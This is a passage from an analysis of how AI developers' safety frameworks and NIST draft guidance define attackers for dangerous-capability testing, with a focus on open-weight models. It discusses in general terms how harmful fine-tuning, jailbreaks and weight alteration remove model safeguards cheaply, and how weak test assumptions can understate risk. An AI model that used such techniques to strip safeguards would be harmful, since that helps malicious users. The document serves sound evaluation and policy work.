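Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic define at least some attackers by education. This is practical because testers can recruit people with a given degree and an auditor can check that they did. But the companies label the same education differently. Microsoft calls a person with a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics) "medium-skilled", while Anthropic counts the same person as having a basic technical background. OpenAI would call that person a novice if the degree was relevant. Microsoft and Anthropic may therefore be describing the same graduate, even though Microsoft's label suggests a more skilled attacker.

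A degree is also a loose measure of what someone can do. "STEM education" covers both a civil engineer and a microbiologist, who would need very different help with a biological weapon. Amazon's "non-subject matter expert" is looser still, because it covers everyone except experts in the subject, from a teenager to a chemistry professor who has never grown a virus.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates a model partly by the skill of the person it helps. If a model gives someone with a relevant PhD some help in developing a known weapon, Microsoft rates it Medium and can deploy it with ordinary safeguards. If it gives a medium-skilled person meaningful help in developing and delivering the same weapon, the rating is High, and Microsoft must review the model further and add mitigations. A trial that recruited only PhDs could therefore miss evidence that a model should be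 rated High.

An attacker's education doesn't indicate their persistence either. Zhang gives the example of a test that counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in a set number of attempts. Testers might allow 5 attempts or 100. The right number depends on the attacker's time and money, so testers can't determine it from a framework that specifies only a degree.

### Magic's student with a million dollars

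Magic's framework is the oldest in the survey and describes the attacker most specifically. Magic is concerned about a model that would give a student "a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure". The framework specifies the student's skill, time, budget and aim, so a tester could plan an experiment from it. An outsider could also object if the experiment lasted three weeks instead of the specified three months.

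The description omits training data, other tools and accomplices. "Compute" could mean running the model many times or retraining it, which call for different tests. "Substantial chance" could mean 10 percent or 60 percent. The combination is also slightly odd, because few undergraduates have a million dollars to spend on computing. It might fit a student working for a criminal group or a government, but that student would probably have help.

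Even so, a dubious figure is more useful than a vague term like "well-resourced", because it gives people a specific claim to dispute. Someone who thinks $1 million is too low can explain why and propose $5 million.

Magic describes the attacker less carefully for weapons, where Zhang quotes only "non-expert malicious actor or an expert", which includes everybody. The difference within one short document suggests that Magic could have written a fuller description for weapons. Perhaps it didn't because a company that builds coding models knows far more about hackers than about biologists.

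### "Even a determined actor"

G42 uses a phrase close to OpenAI's "determined attackers". Zhang's survey lists "Even a determined actor", from page 8 of G42's framework, under both weapons and hacking. The quotation stops before the verb, so the survey doesn't show what G42 commits to doing about such an actor. "Even" suggests that the rest of the sentence limits what the actor could achieve, which would make it a standard for safeguards rather than an instruction to testers. That is an inference from one word, and it would be a mistake to cite the phrase as a promise to test against determined attackers.

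G42's phrase, like OpenAI's, describes only the attacker's motive. OpenAI's paper added a rough budget and a level of expertise, but Zhang found no budget, team size or time period in G42's framework.

G42's other wordings are more informative. The "individual with only introductory biology experience" is an uplifted actor with less education than Anthropic's STEM graduate. Zhang also quotes G42's list of methods, "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage". Because it includes fine-tuning, this list comes closer than any other wording in the table's sources to describing a modifier, the person who alters released weights. But it doesn't specify how much of each technique to apply.

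G42 says it developed the framework with METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. G42 still listed the framework among its policies in its October 2025 *Responsible AI Transparency Report*.

### Microsoft's rule on test resources

Microsoft's framework links its testing to the attacker more directly than most. It requires "concerted efforts" to bring out a model's full abilities, including fine-tuning it for the dangerous task and connecting it to the most helpful tools. The resources for this work "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors in threat models" for each danger. The rule appeared in the 2025 version and has hardly changed.

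"Extrapolated" probably means that testers don't have to spend as much as the attacker would. They can test at several smaller budgets and extend the trend, which is a sensible way to estimate what a rich attacker could do. Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a hacking benchmark after $1,000 of extra training and 30 percent after $10,000. If each further tenfold increase adds ten points, an attacker with $100,000 would reach 40 percent and one with $10 million would reach 60 percent.

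One weakness of the method is that abilities don't always improve smoothly. For example, no trend drawn from the released gpt-oss's answers about biological threats would have predicted its scores after OpenAI's testers trained it not to refuse.

The bigger weakness is that Microsoft publishes no budget for any of its actors, so testers don't know where to stop. It gives education levels for experts and medium-skilled people, and describes one hacker as "well-resourced and expert". Budget can change the result. In the example, if the danger threshold is 50 percent, the model passes against the attacker with $100,000 and fails against the one with $10 million. Zhang points out that a promise of realism can be checked only if the developer has said who the realistic attacker is.

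Microsoft may have fuller descriptions of threat actors that it doesn't publish. The 2026 version of its framework added a passage on risk modelling, which Microsoft does with outside experts to prioritise specific scenarios and threat actors. The framework also requires testers to record the assumptions behind each evaluation. If those records include the attacker's money and time, an auditor could check whether the testers extrapolated far enough. Microsoft promises to publish information about relevant evaluations but doesn't commit to publishing these assumptions.

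A literal reading of the rule could also produce a weak test of an open-weight model. Microsoft's Critical rating for weapons covers a model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. That person has few resources, so a tester might extrapolate only to what those resources allow. This is reasonable for a closed model, which the person can use only as Microsoft serves it. With published weights, the same person can download a copy that a professional team has altered, so the relevant resources are the team's. The rule works for open weights only if the threat model includes both the low-skilled person and the team.

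### How Anthropic's team changed

Anthropic has revised its description of the more capable attacker several times. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By April 2026, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) referred instead to threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", the wording in Zhang's survey. On 26 May, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had revised the threshold again to track the danger better.

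The threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version on METR's tracker, *Published company policies*, now concerns a model that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. With such a model, a "well-resourced team" could complete work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international universities.

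This improves on "moderately resourced" by specifying the team's approximate money and skill, and what it lacks. These details help a tester decide which steps to examine. Another footnote compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, a fixed baseline like OpenAI's. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm from damage far beyond that of COVID-19 to consequences comparable to it or worse.

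The footnote sets no deadline for the team, and "millions of dollars" could mean $2 million or $50 million. Most of that money might go on laboratories and staff, so it isn't comparable with Magic's $1 million or OpenAI's seven-figure sum, which cover only computing. The policy's table of thresholds still has no row for cyberattacks, so it doesn't describe a hacker whom the model might help.

While the description of the team became more precise, Anthropic removed the rule connecting attackers to tests from its policy. An early version set elicitation at 1 percent of compute. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries". It also admitted then that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers, though it considered the risk of seriously underestimating its models low. In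 version 3.4, the matching requirement appears only in the change log. In the policy itself, Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk, a standard that doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

Zhang includes Anthropic among the companies that aim for realism in testing, but the passage Zhang quotes as evidence comes from an appendix on safeguards and doesn't commit Anthropic to making tests realistic. In it, Anthropic explains that it would rather specify what a developer must argue, and which actors the argument should address, than list security controls in advance.

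Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53, where the description of the attacker may also have legal weight. According to Zhang, the March 2026 edition used the same phrase, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", as version 3.1 of the company's voluntary policy. A change to the voluntary policy doesn't automatically change the compliance framework.

### Users, thieves and people who download

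Several of the wordings in Zhang's survey come from passages about stealing weights, so they are easy to misread as descriptions of the person a test should imitate. Google DeepMind's is the clearest case. In the full sentence, the company reasons that the "low to medium resourced actors" who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to be capable thieves. It compares them with the third of RAND's five levels, which covers cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Google DeepMind correctly distinguishes the person who would use the model's help from the person who would steal the weights. But it describes the first person's resources in order to decide how well to guard the weights, not how hard to test the model.

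The reasoning, at least as quoted, also has a gap for closed models. A skilled thief could steal the weights and post them online, where less capable people could find them.

Low-resourced actors matter less in a discussion of theft because they can't break into Google. This argument fails for open weights, because once the weights are public, these actors become the main concern.

An earlier version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* based its thresholds partly on the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. This wording, like that of the AI Act, leaves the company to decide which paths are foreseeable.

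For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers show that "individual users and relatively small teams" won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use a company's products or steal its weights. For new weapons, the standard rises to "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors", who should be unlikely to succeed by reliably getting past refusals or through "unauthorized access to or modification of models". For models that could automate research in key fields, it rises again to teams backed by top-tier states.

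Assuming a stronger attacker as the model becomes more dangerous is sensible, and developers of open-weight models could do the same for anyone who modifies the weights. But Anthropic assumes that this person is an intruder or insider who alters the weights without permission, while someone who downloads an open-weight model has permission to use it and usually to retrain it. Read literally, Anthropic's recommendation covers only harm through products and harm through theft. A developer that used the same wording for an open-weight model would leave out downloading, which is the normal way to get the model.

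Microsoft's framework more carefully separates people who might steal a model's weights from people the model might help. Its security section covers the first group. It requires protection against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" for High-risk models and calls for exercises that simulate people trying to steal weights. The thresholds describe only the second group.

### Carrying a threshold over to open weights

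When a threshold is written for a closed model, its description of who gets help, and with what, works just as well for an open one. If it would be a disaster for a STEM graduate to get serious help with a known biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether the model runs on a company's servers or on the graduate's laptop. But the test for whether a model has reached the threshold, and the developer's options if it has, may not work for an open model.

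Under Microsoft's framework, a model can qualify for the lowest weapons rating, Low, if it "does not respond to queries" about developing and delivering such weapons. A closed model that reliably refuses may deserve that rating, but an open-weight model that refuses just as reliably doesn't, because its refusals may not last. Microsoft's requirement to fine-tune during testing should catch this, but a developer that copied the threshold without the requirement would only measure whether the unmodified model refuses.

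Publishing a model's weights also changes how many people can get access to an unguarded version. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its concern about known weapons involved "large numbers of users having access to unguarded models". It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's refusals on almost any subject, was more likely to cause this than theft, and gave that as one reason to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard. That judgement is plausible for a closed model. When a developer publishes weights, though, one competent person can give many users an unguarded model by altering the weights and uploading the copy.

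Microsoft can deploy a High-risk model once mitigations lower its rating to Medium or Low. These include refusals, monitoring for abuse and a gradual release to trusted users. Anthropic relies on filters around the model, access controls and payments to people who report ways to bypass them. Almost none of these measures would still work once the weights are published. As under OpenAI's framework, a High rating would therefore probably stop an open-weight release, which gives the developer a stronger reason to rate the model just below High.

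Microsoft's 2026 version contains one provision that fits open weights fairly well, though it wasn't written for them. The 2025 version required a new in-depth assessment at least every six months. The 2026 version instead requires one after a material change in a deployed model's risk, and its first example is "the ability to fine-tune the model". Publishing the weights gives everyone that ability, so Microsoft would have to reassess a closed model that it later opened. The provision covers only models that have already had an in-depth assessment, which Microsoft reserves for those that show frontier capabilities on general benchmarks. Otherwise, the framework mentions open-weight models only as part of the baseline, when Microsoft asks how much its own model adds to what people can already download.

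## Other developers that release weights

Zhang's survey also covers Meta and NVIDIA, which both publish model weights. Meta describes several attackers in its framework, including one who retrains a released model. Zhang found no description of an attacker in NVIDIA's framework, and the survey doesn't include Mistral AI or any Chinese developer. For many of these companies, the best public evidence is what they reported when they released a model.

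### The adversary in Meta's framework

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. It replaced Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which already considered state and non-state actors. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as more rigorous. Meta gives each model one of three ratings: moderate or lower, high, or critical. A model is rated high if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios.

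When Meta tests its safeguards, it models "competent, incentivized adversaries whose capabilities reflect the specific deployment context". For a closed model, these are people who can send it requests and who use the best available prompting and jailbreak techniques. If Meta releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, it also considers adversaries "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Meta explicitly describes an attacker who modifies the model, whereas OpenAI's framework only gives fine-tuning as an example.

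In Meta's description, "competent" describes the adversary's skill, "incentivized" describes the motive, and "deployment context" describes the access. None of these terms specifies the adversary's money, time or data. Meta explains that it wants realistic scenarios instead of "a fixed enumeration of attack techniques". It has good reason not to list techniques, since the list would soon be out of date, but it could still specify a budget, such as $1 million, and let testers use the newest methods.

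Meta treats released weights and a fine-tuning service as the same case, although the two give the person modifying the model different powers. A company that sells fine-tuning keeps the weights, so it can inspect customers' training data and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can also remove parts of the network or merge it with another model. Casper and colleagues list both among the changes known to weaken a model's safeguards, and report that researchers haven't yet tested them against defences designed to resist tampering. A test that defines the attacker by "continued training" wouldn't necessarily include these changes.

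Meta has made a separate commitment, in a public policy, on measuring dangerous capability. If it is considering releasing a model's weights, it "will engage in domain-specific capability training" to estimate the most the model could do. This resembles OpenAI's test of gpt-oss. The wording is firmer than the rest of Meta's guidance on fine-tuning, which describes what testing "may include".

Meta doesn't specify how long testers should fine-tune a model. It does have a useful stopping rule for AI agents, which get a large allowance of text, up to the model's limit or until performance stops improving. This reduces the need to guess how much money an attacker has, because once extra text stops helping, a richer attacker gains nothing by paying for more. Meta could apply the same rule to fine-tuning, although a plateau would show only the limit of the testers' own data and methods.

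Meta also writes that it "may take into account monetary costs" and access to computing, restricted materials and laboratories. Zhang quotes part of this sentence as evidence that Meta aims for realism, but leaves out the word "may". Considering costs could make a test stronger or weaker, because a developer might use them to justify a larger fine-tuning run or to argue that misuse would be too expensive to worry about.

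Meta comes closest to explaining an upper limit on the attacker when it discusses AI control of drones and other machines, a danger it doesn't yet formally test for. It suggests that testers could use publicly available control software, because anyone with much better private software probably has the resources to build specialised models anyway. OpenAI similarly excluded attackers who could train a model like gpt-oss themselves. The argument is weaker in Meta's case because good control software probably costs far less than a capable model, so some attackers could afford only the software.

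### Skill and resources in the weapons scenarios

Meta describes attackers in most detail for chemical and biological weapons, where it assumes a stronger group as the weapon becomes more dangerous.

| Outcome Meta wants to prevent | Attacker in the scenarios | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of known medium-impact weapons | "Small cells of low or moderate skill actors" | Money, time, and where low skill ends |
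| Spread of high-impact weapons comparable to known ones | "A well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" | The budget, and what counts as high skill |
| Development of new high-impact biological weapons | "A group with extensive resources", with high-skilled actors | Whether "extensive" means more than "well-resourced" |

These descriptions are more informative than a bare label such as "expert" because they combine skill with organisation and, in two cases, resources. However, Meta's list of definitions covers "substantially contribute" and "uniquely enabling" but none of the levels of skill or wealth. Meta also mentions graduate-level and PhD-level knowledge beside the scenarios. This refers to what the model would need to know, but a reader could easily mistake it for the attacker's education.

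In Meta's first scenario, the attacker who gains capability from the model is a small cell of less skilled people. Meta doesn't connect this cell with the person who modifies the model in its passage on safeguards, so the framework doesn't require testers to give less skilled participants a retrained model.

Meta may have more detailed descriptions that it hasn't published. It says it is withholding the full steps of each scenario while it decides how to balance transparency and security. Security is a sensible reason to withhold the steps towards a weapon, but a much weaker reason to withhold the attacker's budget, because knowing the budget doesn't show anyone how to build a weapon. Magic published an attacker's budget in 2024.

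The framework also uses two baselines for marginal risk. Meta includes an outcome only if the same attacker couldn't already achieve it at the same cost with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". But it defines an uplift study as a comparison with a control group that can use textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". A new open-weight model could therefore add a lot of risk relative to the first baseline and almost none relative to the second, which gets stronger with every model release. Meta doesn't explain how to reconcile them.

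### Ten attempts at a hacking challenge

Meta's cyber scenarios describe the target and the savings in cost or time, but not the attacker. One scenario concerns software flaws that teams of human experts would need at least a month to find. Zhang lists the phrase about expert teams as Meta's description of a threat actor, but the framework uses it to describe how hard the flaws are to find. The scenario therefore covers any user of the model, whether a student or an intelligence agency.

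The test depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For internal use, testers examine the base model. For Meta's own apps and access through its servers, they add tools and supporting software. For released weights, they also fine-tune the model. Testers begin with simple hacking challenges and allow ten attempts at each. If the model's success rate is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and doesn't need to run more realistic tests.

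The limit on attempts is in effect an assumption about how long an attacker will keep trying. A limit of ten can make a large difference, since OpenAI's researchers expected gpt-oss to need hundreds of attempts per challenge to solve most of a harder set. Someone running a downloaded model on their own computer can keep trying for little more than the cost of electricity. However, Meta's first stage uses easy challenges, and a model that often fails those in ten attempts is unlikely to carry out a complete attack on a company. The rule is also easy for an outsider to check.

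A model that reaches 75 percent in any category is provisionally rated high, and Meta won't release it in that form until harder tests are complete. Those tests would confirm the rating if, for example, the model completed a full attack on a simulated corporate network within ten attempts and without setting off the network's standard defences.

Meta promises to study the "motivation, funding, and skill of relevant attackers and defenders", but only after a model has reached the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability. That study would be more useful before testing, because testers need to know the attacker's funding and skill to decide how many attempts to allow and how much to fine-tune the model.

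### Whether a high rating stops a release

In Meta's 2025 framework, a high rating meant "Do not release" and a critical rating meant "Stop". The 2026 version changed these to "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". It also replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" as the main standard for a high or critical rating. The new standard is easier to meet, so more models should be rated high, but Meta can now release a high-rated model if its safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower.

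As an example of what it might accept for biological weapons, Meta says a model should refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on BioTIER, a test of refusals, and at least 40 percent of the time under a typical set of attacks. An attacker could therefore get unsafe answers up to 60 percent of the time. Monitoring might catch that attacker if the model is closed, but further training may remove even the remaining refusals from an open-weight model, as it did with gpt-oss. Meta says it may set a higher standard when the form of release increases the risk.

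A higher percentage wouldn't help much if the testers only used prompts. Under Meta's own description of the adversary, the safeguards on released weights also have to withstand continued training, and existing defences do this poorly. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack these defences, the best last only around several hundred training steps. One step usually uses several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Even so, the results suggest that designers tend to assume a weaker attacker than outsiders do.

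The time and money an attack takes matter more than the number of steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If Meta faithfully tests against a competent person who can retrain the model, it is hard to see how refusals alone could bring a high-risk open-weight model down to moderate. But the framework doesn't state this, and a company that assumed the person had very little time could conclude that refusals are enough.

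Meta promises to publish a preparedness report for each release its framework covers, including details of elicitation and the "time and resources spent". Readers could use these to estimate how strong an attacker the testers imitated. The EU Code requires similar information, but providers send it to the AI Office and needn't publish most of it. Meta also promises to update the report if a closed model becomes an open one. However, it commits only to publishing reports "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", so one could appear after people have downloaded the weights.

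### Muse Glimmer

Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026, four months after it revised the framework. The model has about 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark, which means it trained the smaller model to imitate the larger one. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows people to alter and redistribute the model.

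*Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's model card, states that Glimmer doesn't count as "Frontier AI" because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta's framework applies to any model trained with at least 10^26 operations. It also applies to a model that is likely to be more capable in a dangerous field than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models anywhere, and to a model at least as advanced as one that Meta has found could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards. Under Meta's reading, its promises to fine-tune a model before releasing the weights and to publish a preparedness report didn't apply to Glimmer.

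Meta assessed Glimmer anyway, "as a matter of prudence", and rated it moderate or lower in all three areas. It ran benchmarks for chemistry and biology. It inferred the ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, which had received the same ratings, because Glimmer is broadly weaker than that model.

The inference is plausible, but Meta may not have fine-tuned Muse Spark for hacking before rating it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the evaluation before the launch of a closed model, and Meta's framework calls for fine-tuning in cyber tests only if the company plans to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. If Meta skipped this step, the rating that Glimmer inherited doesn't reflect what someone could do by retraining it. Specialist training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking scores, so a similar test on Glimmer might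 not have changed the rating, but a short fine-tuning run would have provided direct evidence.

Meta compared Glimmer with other open-weight models on chemistry and biology tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Three of the results are below. VCT is a virology test that Zhang describes as 322 questions developed by PhD-level virologists.

| Model | MBCT | HPCT | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
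| Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | 41.5% | 52.3% | 37.0% |
| Google's Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 50.6% | 54.0% | 43.5% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6 (27 billion) | 45.9% | 48.7% | 33.7% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | 58.9% | 59.6% | 48.0% |

Glimmer scores lower than Gemma 4 on all three tests, and 7 to 17 points lower than Kimi K3. This supports the view that releasing Glimmer added little, since an attacker looking for help with biology could already download a better model. But the scores don't show which model would improve most after harmful fine-tuning.

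Glimmer is also easier to run and alter than the largest open-weight models. A compressed version fits on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face puts the practical minimum for fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights at one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes. Retraining all the weights takes eight processors. An individual could rent either setup, so a test of Glimmer needs to consider attackers who are hobbyists with little money, while a test of a much larger model can focus more on well-funded teams.

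For everyday uses such as chatbots, Meta tested Glimmer with filters on its inputs and outputs, and strongly recommends that people who deploy the model add further protections. This advice helps businesses that want to avoid accidents, but it does nothing about malicious users.

Meta may soon have to apply its framework to released weights more directly. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the company plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. Meta would find it much harder to argue that this model falls outside the framework. A release would call for the promised capability training and an updated preparedness report, which would show how strong a modifier Meta's testers had imitated.

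### What release reports mention

Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports and model cards of ten popular families of open-weight language models. They chose the most downloaded model or family from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face that had released such models in 2025. Only the gpt-oss report mentioned tests of altered weights, and the researchers knew of no other frontier open-weight model with published tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

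The table lists their findings for eight of the ten alongside the attackers in Zhang's survey of frameworks. The other two, LG's EXAONE-Deep and the research model LLaDA, had no mention in either of the first two columns.

| Developer and model | Safety curation of training data | Tests of altered weights | Attacker in the developer's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | Paragraph | Separate paper | Novices, experts and others |
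| Google, Gemma 3 | One to three sentences | No mention | Rough levels of resources |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Paragraph | No mention | Levels of skill and education |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron-Nano | Paragraph | No mention | None |
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Separate section | No mention | Not surveyed |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | One to three sentences | No mention | Not surveyed |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No mention | No mention | Not surveyed |
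| Z.AI, GLM-4.5 | No mention | No mention | Not surveyed |

Companies that describe an attacker in their frameworks don't always report tests against that attacker. Google and Microsoft both describe attackers, but the reports on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 don't mention tests of altered weights. One likely reason is that companies write their frameworks for their most capable models and often publish the weights of smaller ones. Meta gave this reason for Glimmer, and Microsoft reserves its in-depth assessments for models with frontier capabilities. This is reasonable up to a point because small models are less dangerous, but it means that the models people can most easily alter may be tested the least against alteration.

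NVIDIA's report on Nemotron-Nano discusses the safety of the training data, but NVIDIA has not published a specification of the attacker, so outsiders cannot judge whether its tests were strong enough.

Several of these developers also publish separate safety models, including Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and NVIDIA's NemoGuard. Casper and colleagues consider them meaningful contributions but exclude them from the comparison because they are external tools, which an attacker can choose not to run.

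### Developers in China and Mistral AI

Zhang observes that MiniMax and DeepSeek, both major developers of open-weight models, have largely not described threat actors publicly, and concludes that the developers most exposed after release have the least developed public language for discussing attackers. The survey is limited evidence for this because it includes only developers with published frontier safety frameworks, as listed by METR. A company's absence from that list does not show what it has written elsewhere or does internally.

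Z.AI, the Chinese developer formerly known as Zhipu, isn't in Zhang's survey, and its GLM-4.5 report doesn't mention tests of altered weights. Yet in 2026 it worked with Concordia AI on the open-weight risk framework by Tse and colleagues. That framework's four groups of users and attackers describe the people who modify models more usefully than anything most Western companies have published. GLM-4.5 came out before the framework, so its report is weak evidence of whether Z.AI now follows the advice.

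Zhang's survey does not cover Mistral AI, and none of the ten models that Casper and colleagues checked is Mistral's. Mistral signed the EU Code, so it may have described the attacker in detail to the AI Office without outsiders knowing. Alibaba and DeepSeek have made no equivalent commitment under the Code.

### Silence and missing tests

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. They suggest that developers may not run these tests, may run them without reporting them, or may lack effective methods. The last explanation is more plausible for defences against tampering than for the tests, since OpenAI has fine-tuned its own model for harm and published the results.

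A company might also have reasons to keep such results private. Attackers could use a report that a few hours of training greatly increased a model's dangerous abilities to choose which model to download. The report would also embarrass a company that released the model anyway. These are reasons to withhold the training data and methods, but a company could still disclose that it ran a test, how much it spent and what kind of attacker it assumed.

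If removing a model's safeguards can cost tens of dollars, any company able to train one of these models can afford to test it, so cost can't explain why a developer hasn't. A serious attempt to increase a model's biological or hacking abilities costs far more because it needs specialists and good data. A smaller developer might reasonably run the first test and skip the second, but if its report mentions neither, readers can't tell whether it ran the first.

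Casper and colleagues published the journal version of their survey in March 2026, but they chose its ten language models using download figures from 15 October 2025. The survey doesn't include Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 or Kimi K3, so it doesn't show whether developers reported such tests for those models.

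## Government testing guidance in the United States and Britain

The American and British governments have both published guidance that could help developers describe the attacker more fully. The American guidance is a draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops technical standards. The British guidance comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Neither is binding, and both leave it to the developer to name the attacker. NIST does list the attributes that a description should include, and they cover nearly everything a tester needs to know.

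### Two drafts and no final version

The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, wrote the guidance. It released the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), in July 2024, and NIST announced it as voluntary best practices. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), followed on 15 January 2025 and is much longer, with new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and hacking. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the changes came from comments by more than 70 experts, and further comments were open until 15 March 2025.

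NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024), updated in March 2026, still calls the document a draft and describes it as an active initiative as of August 2025. The January draft lost part of its legal basis five days after it came out, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, from which the draft takes its definition of a "dual-use foundation model." The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025.

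The definition suits open-weight models in that it covers both models that perform very well at dangerous tasks and models that could easily be modified to do so. NIST specifies that a model still qualifies if it comes with safeguards against misuse, so a developer can't avoid the guidance by pointing to its model's refusals. But the definition also requires at least tens of billions of parameters, and many of the altered models that 10a Labs counted on Hugging Face are smaller.

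### What goes into a threat profile

NIST calls a written account of who might misuse a model, and how, a "threat profile". In the July draft, NIST asked developers to specify three things in each profile: the dangerous capability, the actor who might use it, and the malicious task. In the January draft, NIST asks them to describe the task in more detail, setting out the whole chain of steps that leads to harm and explaining how the model would help with each one. It recommends that developers do this before training the model and draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion.

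One capability may need several profiles. NIST gives the example of a model that finds software flaws automatically, which a criminal organisation and a nation state might use in different ways. The developer should also record how it chose its profiles and why it considers their coverage adequate, so a company that profiled only novices would have to explain why it left out other attackers.

The main text of the January draft doesn't list the resources a profile should specify, but the appendix on chemical and biological misuse comes close. It separates state from non-state actors and suggests three non-state examples:

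- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities
- an individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a PhD in a relevant field
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources

The appendix then lists attributes that a developer can use to assess each actor. The table compares these attributes with the eight items that a complete specification needs.

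| Item | What NIST suggests considering | What the developer must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The actor's motivation, and scenarios such as releasing a known agent or designing a new one | Whether a modifier would share an altered copy |
| Machine-learning skill | Ability to build tools around a model, fine-tune it and get past its safeguards | How much of this ability the actor has |
| Domain knowledge | Research experience, including practical knowledge that is hard to write down | The level, except for the example with a PhD |
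| Money and compute | Financial resources for obtaining materials | The sum, and any budget for computing |
| Time | Available time, and deadlines | The number of weeks or months |
| Data | Private datasets for fine-tuning | Their size and quality |
| Organisation | Individuals, groups and states, and their support networks | The size of the team |
| Access to other tools | Laboratories, suppliers and materials | Which of these the actor can use |

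NIST's guidance covers more of these items than any company framework in Zhang's survey, but it specifies almost none of them precisely. "Some funding", for example, could mean $20,000 or $2 million.

For hacking, NIST suggests grouping attackers by motivation and sophistication, as people who defend computer networks already do. A developer might separate state hackers from financially motivated criminals, then divide each group into those who build their own tools and those who use ready-made ones. This builds on a large body of existing work, but the categories describe how well someone can break into a network, which is a poor guide to how well they can retrain a model. A ransomware gang, for example, may be excellent at breaking into networks but have no experience retraining models.

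NIST doesn't ask for separate profiles of the actor who modifies the model and the actor who gains capability from it. One profile can cover both, because it can include more than one actor and must set out a chain of tasks. An open-weight developer could make removing the model's safeguards the first task and assign it to a skilled team, then assign the later tasks to a novice who downloads the modified model. Without that first task, the profile describes a novice using the model with its safeguards intact.

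### When a detailed profile is necessary

For chemical and biological risks, NIST considers detailed profiles necessary mainly when a model may advance the frontier of capabilities "available to malicious actors". Otherwise, a developer can usually use a simpler method, such as comparing its model with a "proxy model", an existing model with similar abilities.

A developer of open-weight models may not be able to use the simpler method even when the best closed models are ahead of its own. A malicious person may be unable to get dangerous help from a closed model whose developer blocks requests and bans accounts. A slightly less capable open-weight model could then advance the frontier of what that person can actually use. The words "available to malicious actors" support this reading, under which a strong open-weight model would need a detailed profile even if it were nowhere near the top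 of the general rankings.

The comparison with a proxy model has a similar problem. NIST describes a developer that compares its model B with a model A whose effect on laboratory work is known from human trials. If B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, the developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable. If B's weights were open, the developer would also have to compare the two models after malicious fine-tuning.

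### How hard testers should try

NIST's two drafts set different standards for elicitation. In the July draft, NIST told developers to assess what an attacker could achieve "given access to the weights of a model" and the ability to connect it to other tools. It told testers to use systems "reasonably optimized" for the task. In the January draft, NIST dropped the reference to weights and told testers to "maximize model performance" through prompts, supporting software, fine-tuning or other means.

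For an open-weight developer, the January wording is stricter in one respect, since "maximize" is a higher standard than "reasonably optimized", and it names fine-tuning as one way to meet that standard. But under the July wording, every developer was supposed to imagine an attacker who holds the weights, and the January recommendation on capability tests no longer describes the attacker's access. Because fine-tuning is only one of several options, a developer could meet the new wording with better prompts alone.

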